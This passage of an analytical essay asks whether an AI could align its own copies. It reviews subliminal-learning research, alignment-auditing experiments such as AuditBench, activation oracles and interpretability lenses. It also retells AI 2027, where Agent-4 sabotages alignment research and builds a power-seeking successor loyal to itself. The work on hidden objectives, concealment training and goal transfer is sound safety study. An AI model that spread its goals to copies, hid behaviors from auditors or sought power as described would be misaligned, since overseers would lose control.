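An AI can pass on its goals by copying its weights, even if it doesn't know what those goals are. If the paper clip AI's liking for bending is spread across billions of weights, a copy of all the weights includes it, whether or not anyone could find it there. Human developers can't copy their own values this way because those values aren't stored in a file. But once they have aligned one model, they can copy that model.

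Copying the parent's weights leaves out information stored elsewhere, such as its current instructions, notes and memory of recent work. The parent can usually pass these on as text. Removing unwanted traits is harder. A parent that knows it cuts corners on long tasks will pass on that habit along with its goal unless it trains the copy further, which risks changing the goal too.

A copy that is cheaper to run may act differently on the same goal because it has less time to think. Salib makes a similar point about an AI that only upgrades its hardware, which he compares to an emulation of a human brain running much faster than the original person. The emulation would solve problems differently because the value of its time would change, and it would find the slow physical world awkward to deal with. Salib thinks such a change might even produce new goals. For a copy with less time to think,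 the reverse applies. Careful planning takes up a larger share of its time, so it may take shortcuts that the parent would reject, even if it has exactly the same goals.

### Goals that refer to "me"

Even a perfect copy can be a rival to its parent if its goal refers to whoever holds it, as in Salib's example of the metal benders. Suppose the parent and the copy share M tons of metal, and bend m₁ and m₂ tons of it. With the goal "maximize the metal that I bend", the parent tries to raise m₁ and the copy tries to raise m₂. Since m₁ + m₂ ≤ M, once metal runs short, every ton the copy bends is a ton the parent can't bend. The same conflict arises with any copy that wants to "maximize what I make".

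If the goal were "maximize the metal that we bend", both systems would try to raise the total, m₁ + m₂, regardless of which one did the bending. Salib accepts this exception for AIs that share credit for every paper clip.

Salib expects self-referring goals to be the default because training rewards a system for what it does itself. That reason is weaker when the reward depends on the result of a small team, since each member still noticeably affects it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 trains partly by working in huge simulated corporations made up of its own copies. The individual copies become indifferent to shutdown, which happens to them all the time, while the collective wants to survive and expand. This scenario is fictional, but it is a reasonable guess about how an AI could develop goals about "we" instead of "I". A parent with that history could copy its weights without creating competitors.

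Copying alone doesn't work for a parent with a selfish goal such as "maximize the metal I bend", because in the copy "I" refers to the copy. The parent wants the copy's goal to be "maximize the metal that the parent bends". To change what "I" refers to and leave everything else alone, the parent would have to edit the copy or train it further, and either way it would again have to specify a goal. The parent can take the metal back from a weaker copy, although ten thousand copies that all want metal for themselves would be a serious nuisance.

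### Distilling the parent's outputs

Distillation works with any student network, including one much smaller than the parent. For a prompt x, let p(a|x) be the probability that the parent produces output a, and q(a|x) the probability that the student does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the parent's:

KL(parent, student) = Σₐ p(a|x) · ln[ p(a|x) / q(a|x) ].

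The distillation loss is the average of this over the N training prompts:

L = (1/N) Σₓ KL(parent, student).

Training adjusts the student's weights to lower L, which reaches zero only if the student's probabilities equal the parent's on every training prompt. Suppose the paper clip parent can either bend another clip or wait, and that it bends with probability 0.9 while the student bends with probability 0.8. Then

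KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so in practice the trainer does this calculation at every position in the text.

The method's weakness is that its formula contains only the training prompts. Suppose every training prompt offers a choice between bending and waiting, and two students, A and B, answer them all identically. Later someone installs a mold, and both students get a prompt that offers a choice between bending and casting.

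| | Parent | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every training prompt (bend / wait) | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| KL on every training prompt | | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| New prompt (bend / cast) | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.9 |
| KL on the new prompt | | 0.037 | 1.76 |

Student A learned to like bending, and student B learned to like finished clips. Both have the same training loss, so the parent can't use it to pick A. Training longer on the same prompts would not help, because both students could reach zero loss and still disagree about the mold. The parent has to think of including a casting case, as it does when it judges finished clips.

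The example slightly understates what distillation can transfer, because it allows only two outputs per prompt. A real language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary. When the parent reads a sentence about bending wire, it gives a tiny probability to the word "cast", so a student that has to match all of the parent's probabilities gets a faint hint about casting from a text that never mentions it. A student that sees only the outputs the parent happened to produce doesn't get this hint in the same form, but experiments show that even those outputs can carry much more information than a reader would notice.

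### A love of cats in a list of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) described the experiment's design and repeated it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
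2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, usually 10,000 of them. The student is the same model without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student, in 50 different ways, what its favorite animal is.

A student model trained on numbers from a cat-loving teacher often says that its favorite animal is the cat. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix) in Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model. Nief and colleagues got it to work for several more. The unmodified Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned them in up to 50.4 percent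 when the researchers trained and tested it with Qwen's default instruction.

Cloud and colleagues tried the same thing with a teacher and a student that had started from different random weights, and the preference did not pass. They offered a mathematical reason, and a simplified version of it is short. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model that both start from, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's weights, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. On the training prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one training step to reduce the squared difference moves by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

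Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or sideways, never away from it. This is true for any prompts, including lists of numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The result covers only the direction of the step, so the student may not move far enough to start talking about cats.

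### What carries the preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher roughly like a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. They calculated this vector by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction. When they removed the vector but left the instruction in place, the teacher's number lists stopped passing on the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the instruction, its number lists passed the preference on. The student learned a vector pointing in a similar direction, and undoing that part of its training removed more than half of the new behavior.

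This explains how training on numbers can make a student talk about cats. Adding the cat vector makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also shifts the teacher's choice of numbers in arbitrary ways that depend on that network's wiring. The student has to reproduce those shifts. If it has the same wiring, learning the cat vector is a good way to do so, and this also makes it talk about cats. In another network, a different vector would explain the same numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the teacher behaves almost like a random network when it produces the numbers, so the student can trace them back to the right preference only if it has the same internal structures.

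The signal that passes a teacher's preferences to a student may sit in a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues looked for the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Hiding these positions from the student mostly stopped it from picking up the teacher's preference.

Researchers also disagree about which training conditions the effect requires. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. They found that the effect is strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanishes when training adjusts all of the weights. Blank and colleagues concluded that it requires a particular family of training algorithms. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced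 it in a small model without either condition. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also cites a finding by Feng that it occurs with add-ons of every size once the experimenter adjusts the speed of learning and the amount of data.

### How much a shared base model matters

Tang and colleagues also tested the claim that teacher and student must share a base model. They used Pythia, a family of small language models that includes several versions with the same design but different random starting weights or a different order of training text. For each pairing of teacher and student, they counted how many students were more likely to name the teacher's favorite animal than any of the control students, which had trained on numbers from a model with no special preference. They then measured how much more likely those students were to name the animal than their own matched controls.

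| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 points |

The result in every row is far above chance, so a shared base model is not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference. To pass on its preferences through number lists, a parent should give them to a student with the same base model.

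Preferences can pass between different models when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Tang and colleagues had the student continue ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. The teacher's preferences passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some of different sizes, and students built from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage. A few hundred distinct texts, each reused many times, gave about 90 percent of the effect of 20,000.

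The preference seems to transfer through faint hints in the teacher's probabilities. The researchers had removed the target animal from the text, but a teacher that liked bears put bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the unmodified model. When the researchers deleted 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer within a single model dropped sharply but did not disappear. Between a smaller teacher and a larger student, it almost vanished. So training on full probabilities can pass a preference to an unrelated student, but mostly through related words that a reader of the text can't see.

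### What a lineage passes on

These findings weaken the conclusion drawn from students A and B. If the student is another copy of the parent's base model, examples that show only bending and waiting may still push it toward the parent's liking for bending, because the step from θ₀ leans toward the parent on any prompts. A human developer who writes examples by hand doesn't get this help, because a human shares no weights with the student. The parent's advantage here doesn't depend on intelligence, and developers who distill one of their own models get it too.

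But the advantage is largest where the copy saves the least compute. A student with the parent's starting weights is the same size as the parent, so the parent has to quantize it or limit its thinking to reduce the compute it uses. A smaller network can't share those starting weights, and transfer through numbers between models of different sizes was weak. Even with full probabilities, the Pythia model with 160 million weights passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but picked up little from any of them. A parent making smaller copies would need transfer from larger models to smaller ones.

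The inherited preference can also depend strongly on context. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on the wolf-loving model's numbers, using a standard instruction that named the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers under that instruction, 13.0 percent with no instruction, and 0.9 percent under an instruction that named it Qwen, which was well below the unmodified model's rate. A parent that checked its copy only under the training instruction would think the transfer had completely succeeded, but the preference could be much weaker when the copy worked under other instructions.

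These traits are also very simple. A preference for an animal can fit in one steering vector, and Blank and colleagues found that an instruction passes to the student only if it acts like one. In Qwen, steering toward raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and none of the four preferences passed. A goal made up of many competing drives might fail in the same way. The student may not even acquire a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that when the teacher loves owls, the usual tests can't distinguish a student that likes owls from one that merely thinks about owls more often. So a parent that wants to bend metal might produce a copy that often mentions bending metal without wanting to do it.

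The channel can also transmit traits that the parent does not want to pass on. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work in which students picked up capabilities and backdoors (hidden triggers for some behavior). *Subliminal Steering* cites studies in which misaligned teachers made their students measurably misaligned. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with one trait often became more likely to show related traits as well, particularly early in training.

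The parent can't tell how much of a trait its copies will pick up by reading the data, since in these experiments the researchers had already deleted everything that referred to the trait. It can't judge by the strength of its own preference either. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a fondness for bears by training them on documents that said people love bears. Moving those statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teachers about equally fond of bears, but the students picked up much less of the preference. So two parents that behave alike may pass on their preferences to different degrees.

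A parent that humans failed to align could spread its goals without trying to. If developers use its outputs to train other models from the same base, those models may pick up some of its traits even if the developers filter the text.

### Repeating the training

A parent could instead train a smaller network with the same data, rewards and environments used in its own training, in the hope of producing the same goal. The result would strictly be a sibling rather than a copy. Human developers are at least as well placed to do this, since they designed the training and the parent may not have access to it.

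Whether training a copy the same way would give it the parent's goals depends on what those goals are. Salib argues that for any training objective there are many other goals, perhaps infinitely many, that correlate with it during training. An agent probably earns its first rewards by pursuing one of these substitutes, and later training builds on that strategy because improving it is easier than starting again. On this account, which substitute the agent ends up with depends heavily on luck early in training. For example, an AI trained to make paper clips may like bending only because it happened to bend its first successful clip. A second training run could produce a different substitute.

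Some goals depend less on luck. Almost any task goes better with more resources and without interruption, so a desire for resources or for staying switched on might well appear repeatedly across training runs. The parent could then count on its sibling to share those goals. But they are also the goals most likely to put the two in conflict, if each wants the resources for itself.

The table of Pythia models gives some idea of how similar siblings are. Models that read the same text in the same order but started from different random weights passed preferences to each other through numbers only weakly, so the internal connections between a given preference and given numbers must differ between them. Tang and colleagues also followed several such models through pretraining. In each, the ability to pass on preferences this way rose sharply at some point, but the timing and size of the rise varied.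 These results show that training on the same text in the same order can produce different networks. They don't concern goals directly, though, and two networks with different internal connections could still have the same goals.

The parent could remove the randomness by reusing its exact starting weights and data order, but it would then be repeating the whole training run to reproduce itself, when it could have just copied the file. It can't do this with a smaller network, whose layers have different dimensions and so need different starting weights.

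The parent could also repeat only the last part of its own training, starting from its base model. The copy would then share most of the parent's internal structure, but the repeated training has to closely match the original. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, and a much more intense round of training then distorts what it inherited until little remains.

### A goal of serving the parent

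The parent can avoid the question of what its goals are by making the copy loyal to it. *AI 2027* tells the best-known story about this, in the ending where the AI companies keep racing. An AI called Agent-4 has to design its successor, Agent-5. At first it knows as little as people do about how goals work in a network, and it is unsure which of its drives are its real goals. It puts off most of these questions and builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so that Agent-4 can keep growing in whatever ways it wants.

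The plan's success in the story is no evidence that it would work in reality. The story assumes that 300,000 superhuman researchers running at 60 times human speed are enough for Agent-4 to succeed. Agent-4 also learns to read its own network and rewrites much of it as understandable code, so even in the story, instilling the deference goal takes a lot of work. "Make the world safe for Agent-4" is much shorter than a full account of what Agent-4 wants, but a trainer still has to get that goal into the network and check that it is there.

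An ordinary trainer would probably reward the copy for doing what the parent wants. The copy could then learn a substitute, as the key collector did, and seek the parent's approval instead, because in training doing what the parent wants nearly always earns approval. Such a copy would look loyal until it had a chance to hide a mistake. The scenario describes the same failure when humans train an early model, Agent-1, which often tells researchers what they want to hear.

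The story also illustrates how a goal of deference can lead an AI to seek power. Agent-5 gathers power and removes threats from the start, before it knows what Agent-4 wants, because both are useful whatever Agent-4 turns out to want. A weaker copy could do much less, but would have the same incentive.

A loyal copy may also serve preferences that its parent would disown. According to the *AI 2027* margin notes, Agent-4's goals were a "complicated kludgy mess". Two generations later, the AIs that inherited the task have covered the Earth in laboratories and bred human-like creatures that sit in office-like rooms and excitedly approve of everything, to satisfy some of Agent-4's drives. Nobody in the story asks Agent-4 whether it still wants the creatures, and on reflection it might well have rejected them.

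### When the parent is absent, busy or undecided

A copy that can ask its parent about everything does not need to know much about the parent, but the copy will find it difficult to defer when the parent can't answer.

If the parent is absent, the copy has to predict what the parent would say. A copy with the parent's weights can ask itself what it would say. Experiments on self-prediction suggest that a model can sometimes predict its own next answer better than another model can, and a near-identical copy might share that ability. A small distilled copy has a less accurate model of the parent. In this respect deference suits stronger successors better than weaker copies. In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, Agent-5 is clever enough to work out what Agent-4 would like. However, when the parent returns, it can easily understand a weaker copy's questions and check its guesses.

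If the parent is busy, each question takes time it could spend on other work. A sensible rule is for a copy to ask whenever p · L > c, where p is the probability that its guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the loss from taking up the parent's time. If 10,000 copies each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes the parent ten seconds, the answers take almost 28 hours of the parent's time for every hour of work. The parent would need 28 instances of itself just to answer questions, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating to copies that use less compute. The copies therefore have to ask rarely, which requires them to estimate p. A weak copy is bad at this, so it will ask about cases that confuse it but not about cases in which it is confidently wrong.

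A copy can't learn its parent's goals by asking if the parent hasn't decided what they are. Suppose the parent hasn't settled whether it values bending metal in itself or only the clips that bending produces. If the copy bends all the available metal, it makes the decision for the parent. If it leaves the metal untouched, it keeps both options open but gets no work done. A reasonable copy might bend a little and save the rest, but to choose the amount, it has to estimate how likely each answer is and how long the parent will take to decide.

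An undecided parent is also open to influence. A copy that must satisfy the parent's eventual opinion can make its task easier by shaping that opinion, for example by reporting only the problems with casting. The parent could forbid this, but it also wants honest reports that might change its mind, and it is hard to write a simple rule that allows those and forbids manipulation. A cleverer parent is harder to mislead, so this should be a smaller problem for it than for humans with an AI more capable than themselves.

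The copy also has to know who the parent is. An AI may be running as thousands of instances with different instructions and recent experiences, and they may give conflicting orders. Human organizations have the same problem. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the model's written rules require it to follow human orders but are vague about whose. The committee in charge settles this by ranking orders from project leaders above those from other staff, and its own formal decisions above both. A parent would need to give its copies a similar ranking of its instances.

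Humans can also give an AI a deference goal. Training a model to follow instructions is an attempt to do this, and Clymer's hopeful account of AI aligning AI requires little more of the first system than reliably following instructions. Unlike humans, a parent AI can give its copy many answers at machine speed, and the copy may resemble it closely enough to guess its wishes.

### Putting the parent inside the copy

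A forum post, *Outer Alignment is the Necessary Compliment to AI 2027′s Best Case Scenario*, argues that AI systems could align their successors much more easily than humans can, because the older AI can be embedded in the newer one, which would defer to its judgment. The older model is probably much smaller, so the successor could run it many times for each step of its own thinking. As the successor searched through many plans, each run would judge a plan by the older model's goals, and the successor would explore the promising ones further. The older model would only need to recognize good plans, without having to describe its goals.

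This has the same limits as recognition, since the parent's judgment of a plan may not match the goal it acts on. A successor may also be clever enough to find plans that look good to the smaller model but are not. The post does not claim that this would benefit people. It mainly warns that the designer's own values will be more or less random and that successors will then serve them faithfully.

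Embedding the parent in the copy makes little sense when the copy is the smaller system. Suppose one step by the parent takes as much compute as ten steps by the copy. If the parent checks every step, each one takes 11 units of compute, when the parent could have done the work itself with 10. If it checks one step in a hundred, the average rises only from 1 unit to 1.1, but then the parent doesn't need to be embedded, because the copy can send it the occasional plan to review. Greater reliability partly makes up for the extra compute, because a weak copy will have trouble devising a plan that fools a stronger judge.

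The parent could also distill its judgment into a small model and embed it in every copy. The checks would then take little compute, but the small judge is also a weaker copy, so the parent has to make sure it learned the right standard. The judge has a narrower job than a worker, though, since it only scores plans that others propose.

Embedding does make sense for copies that run the parent's own weights with a low limit on thinking, because they already contain the parent. Before an important decision, such a copy can raise the limit, think as the parent would, and then lower it again. It doesn't need a second network, but it does need to recognize which decisions are important.

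## What access to a copy's weights and activations adds

Under Premise 2, the parent has white-box access to its copies. Developers also have this access to their own models, a point often missing from arguments for the optimistic view. Developers can run a model on any input, record every activation, overwrite any weight, and go back to an earlier version if a change turns out badly. The people who lack this access are mostly customers, who send the model text and get text back.

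The parent may even start with less access than developers have. A language model normally runs on servers that other people control and doesn't have a copy of its own weights. To inspect or copy them, it would need permission or have to steal them.

Weights and activations are only numbers, so a trainer still needs a method to get from billions of weights to a statement such as "this copy wants to bend metal". The parent could have better methods than developers, since it might have more labor and speed, share the copy's internal representations, or use itself as a standard of comparison. Clymer adds that AI systems may "think" in the same language.

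### What auditors find now

*Alignment auditing* is the search for hidden or unintended behavior in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier experiments that measured how well auditors do this. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that auditors who could only exchange text with models could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such experiments are hard to repeat with human auditors, because people who have learned what a model is hiding can't audit it again.

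Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI agent. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version flattered users, another quietly favored Russia in policy discussions, and another faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the test answers into the code. Some models learned the behavior from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first many of them admitted the behavior when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which resulted in 56 models.

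The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer and generally more capable model than Llama 3.3. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess identified the hidden behavior. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| What the agent could use | Internal access? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
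| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and a batch of raw text for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and a batch of user messages written by the target | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and a batch of answers whose first words were already filled in | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and a vector that steers the target toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use internal access. For each, another model wrote a large and varied set of prompts, and the agent received all the results. One of the hidden behaviors was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the target was made to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the tools that used internal access helped the agent find this behavior.

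The five tools that read or alter activations helped on the easiest targets, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. After the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did worse than agents with chat alone, by 3.5 points on one group and 3.8 on the other. Steering models toward honesty hurt results in every group, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

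The agent sometimes failed even when it had the evidence. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool that splits a network's activations into components called features, many of which respond to one recognizable theme. On the model that faked programming solutions, it produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy but thinking of the right one is hard.

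This experiment roughly matches the optimistic argument's setup, in which a stronger AI has full access to a weaker one. With its best tool, which did not use that access, the stronger AI missed the planted behavior in more than 40% of runs. A parent would probably do better than Haiku, because it could spend far more than 25,000 tokens and its copies would not normally have been trained to conceal their behavior. But the planted behaviors were narrow additions to a finished model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults that arise more diffusely during training may be harder to find.

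### Labor and speed

In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Clymer imagines 10,000 emulations of the best researchers running at ten times human speed. In three months they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work, but work that has to be done in sequence would advance by only two and a half years. Clymer concedes that this limit may matter a great deal.

Much of the work of interpreting a network divides into independent pieces. The sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, find about 131,000 features in each layer, or about four million in 31 layers. A person checking one feature a minute would need about 34 working years. Instances of a parent could split this work and finish quickly, and they would have to do it only once for all the copies that run the same weights.

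Developers can buy this kind of labor too, and researchers already use language models to write descriptions of features. The agent in *AuditBench* is another example, and its results show that quantity helps. When it had raw text completion as an ordinary tool, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs and succeeded no more often than with chat alone. When software sent the prompts in bulk, its success rate rose to 58 percent. More labor helps less with the contest features, where the agent needed a better idea rather than more data, although more investigators might come up with more ideas.

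In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's only advantage at first is labor. It starts by running huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks, looking for simple algorithms that do the same job. It keeps the techniques that still work on larger networks and finally applies them to itself. *AI 2027* suggests that an AI with plentiful labor would choose this kind of research because it needs a lot of thought and relatively little computing power. This is a guess within a story, but the reasoning would apply to any parent that can run many instances of itself.

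If interpretability research progresses from small networks to large ones, a parent AI could interpret a small copy before it could interpret itself. It would then be able to identify the copy's goals, but not to check whether its own goals were the same.

The parent's labor does have one advantage over the labor developers can buy, in that the parent has more reason to trust it. A developer who uses AI systems to inspect other AI systems must worry that the inspectors are hiding something. Agent-4, for example, deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. A parent that uses its own instances as inspectors has less reason to worry, provided its goal does not set those instances against each other.

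### Shared representations

A *representation* is the pattern of activations a network uses to encode something, such as the idea of a city. Two networks can encode the same idea in completely different patterns. A copy made from the parent's weights should encode most things as the parent does, so the parent might be able to feed the copy's activations into its own network and describe what they mean.

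Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. They took individual features from a target model, Llama 3.1 8B, inserted each one into an explainer model as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to describe what kind of text makes the feature respond. A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" should get the description "city names". They then tested the explainers on new features and on the target's ordinary activations, which are harder to explain because they mix many features.

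| Explainer | Relation to the target | Unseen features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Earlier release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | The same model after chat training | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a fitted translation | Larger model in the same family | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without one | Larger model in the same family | 63.9 | 12.6 |
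| Qwen3 8B | Different family | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The scores for unseen features are a judge's ratings of the descriptions, scaled to 100. The scores for ordinary activations are correlations between the responses predicted from a description and the real responses, also multiplied by 100. The *translation* is a matrix that converts the small model's activations to the large model's format. Li and colleagues fitted it in advance by making the converted activations as close as possible to the large model's activations on the same text.

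Close relatives did about as well as the model itself, but the 70B model did worse, despite being much more capable. Llama 3.1 8B also learned to explain itself from less data than Qwen needed. With 0.8 percent of the training examples, it reached 89 percent of its final score on ordinary activations, while Qwen reached 46 percent of its own lower final score.

Li and colleagues found the same advantage when the explainer had to predict how a change to the target's activations or prompt would affect its answer. In one task, they took activations from a sentence such as "Rome is the capital of" and put them into the target while it read "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. After training, Qwen3 8B was exactly right about itself 64.0 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B was exactly right about Qwen 54.1 percent of the time. In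 another task, the explainer had to predict how a hint would affect the target's answer to a multiple-choice question. Qwen was right about itself 83.4 percent of the time, and Llama was right about Qwen 58.1 percent of the time. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0 percent on the first task and 8.9 percent on the second.

The evidence favors a parent reading a close relative, such as a quantized copy or one the parent has trained a little further. A small distilled copy is more like the 8B model read by the 70B model, where translation recovered a good part of the lost performance but not all of it. In both cases the benefit came from similarity, not from the reader's greater intelligence.

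Human developers can also have a reader that shares the target's representations. Li and colleagues made one by fine-tuning the target, and anyone who holds the weights can do the same. A developer who distrusts the model also has to distrust a reader made from it, but can get around this by making the reader from an earlier version of the model. Li and colleagues say that such explanations always need checking by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

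Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did something close to that. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input, together with a question in plain English, and answers the question. To insert an activation v at a point where the oracle's own activation is h, they compute

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

which gives the inserted pattern the same length as the oracle's own activation, so that it neither swamps the oracle nor disappears. The oracle is a fine-tuned version of the model it reads. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples from the original model, and then used it, with no further training, on versions that other training had changed. It takes very little computing power, about 90 hours on a single high-end chip for a model with 70 billion weights.

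One test used 20 models that play Taboo, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word from the activations alone 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used internal access. For models that followed a secret coded instruction, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. Across four groups of tests, it matched or beat every method that used internal access, and in three of the four it matched or beat all other methods.

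However, these oracles are not yet reliable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucinated answers, vague answers and the lack of any way to verify that an answer reflects what the activations contain. An oracle can also get the right answer by reconstructing the text the model was reading and answering from that. This is less of a worry in the Taboo test, where the secret word was not in the text.

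### The parent as a standard of comparison

A parent can run the copy and itself on the same input x and subtract one set of activations from the other:

d(x) = h_copy(x) − h_parent(x).

If d(x) is zero, the copy processes x just as the parent would. Otherwise, the difference may show what the copying or later training changed.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on models they had fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary conversation, which they included to make the change harder to spot. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, on prompts unrelated to the bad advice. The oracle could often identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, about as well as existing methods for comparing models.

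Developers can make this comparison too, using the model before and after training, but it only describes the change. They still have to decide whether the change is what they wanted, because their standard is a set of human intentions, which has no activations to subtract. The parent's standard is itself, so if it found no difference, it could conclude that the copy has the right goals, even if neither it nor anyone else could say what those goals are. Of the advantages in this section, this one best fits the optimistic argument, but developers get it only after they have aligned a model well enough to use it as the standard for others.

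The method has practical limits. Quantization slightly changes nearly every activation, so d(x) will almost never be exactly zero, and the parent has to distinguish harmless rounding errors from a change in the copy's goals. If the copy is a smaller network, its activations have a different size, so the parent needs a translation like the one for the 70B model, and errors in that translation will show up as differences. The comparison also covers only the inputs the parent tries. Students A and B, who respond identically whenever the choice is between bending and waiting, might differ very little inside until someone installs the mold.

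### Thinking in the same language

Clymer makes his suggestion about a shared language in one sentence, as an example of how AI systems might invent better ways to interpret their successors, and offers no evidence for it. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against it as a claim about AI systems in general. After training, Qwen3 8B scored 21.1 on Llama's ordinary activations, while an untrained Llama 3.1 8B that had to define its own activations scored 43.3, counting the best of five attempts. Models from the same family seem to have something like a common language, but AI systems in general don't seem to share one.

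Copies can diverge from the model they came from. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-4's internal "language" becomes as incomprehensible to Agent-3, the model it was copied from, as Agent-3's is to humans. But Agent-3 is weaker than Agent-4, whereas an AI aligning weaker copies of itself would be the stronger system.

Clymer's idea could also mean that models think partly in concepts that another mind can easily name. There is good evidence for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens measures how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would change the network's final activations, at that position in the text and at later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts:

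J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ ].

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, produces a ranked list of words. These are the words that the activation tends to make the model output, whether or not it ever outputs them.

The researchers tried the lens on the model with the hidden objective from Marks and colleagues' game. That model secretly caters to biases it attributes to the systems that score its answers in training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" were regularly among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the objective. An older, simpler lens found neither word in the misaligned model.

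They also tried the lens on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become more broadly misaligned as a result. On ordinary coding requests, the lens produced words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" just as the model began to answer. The words already appeared when the model had only read documents about cheating and had not yet practiced it. They became more frequent after it learned to cheat in practice and less frequent after safety training, though they did not disappear. They did not appear on requests unrelated to code.

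These lists are in ordinary words, so a human can read them as easily as a parent can. To the extent that models think in a language like this, sharing it gives the parent less of an advantage. The lists are incomplete, though, because the lens can only detect concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The researchers add that a misaligned habit could become so practiced that it runs without using these representations.

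### Changing what is inside

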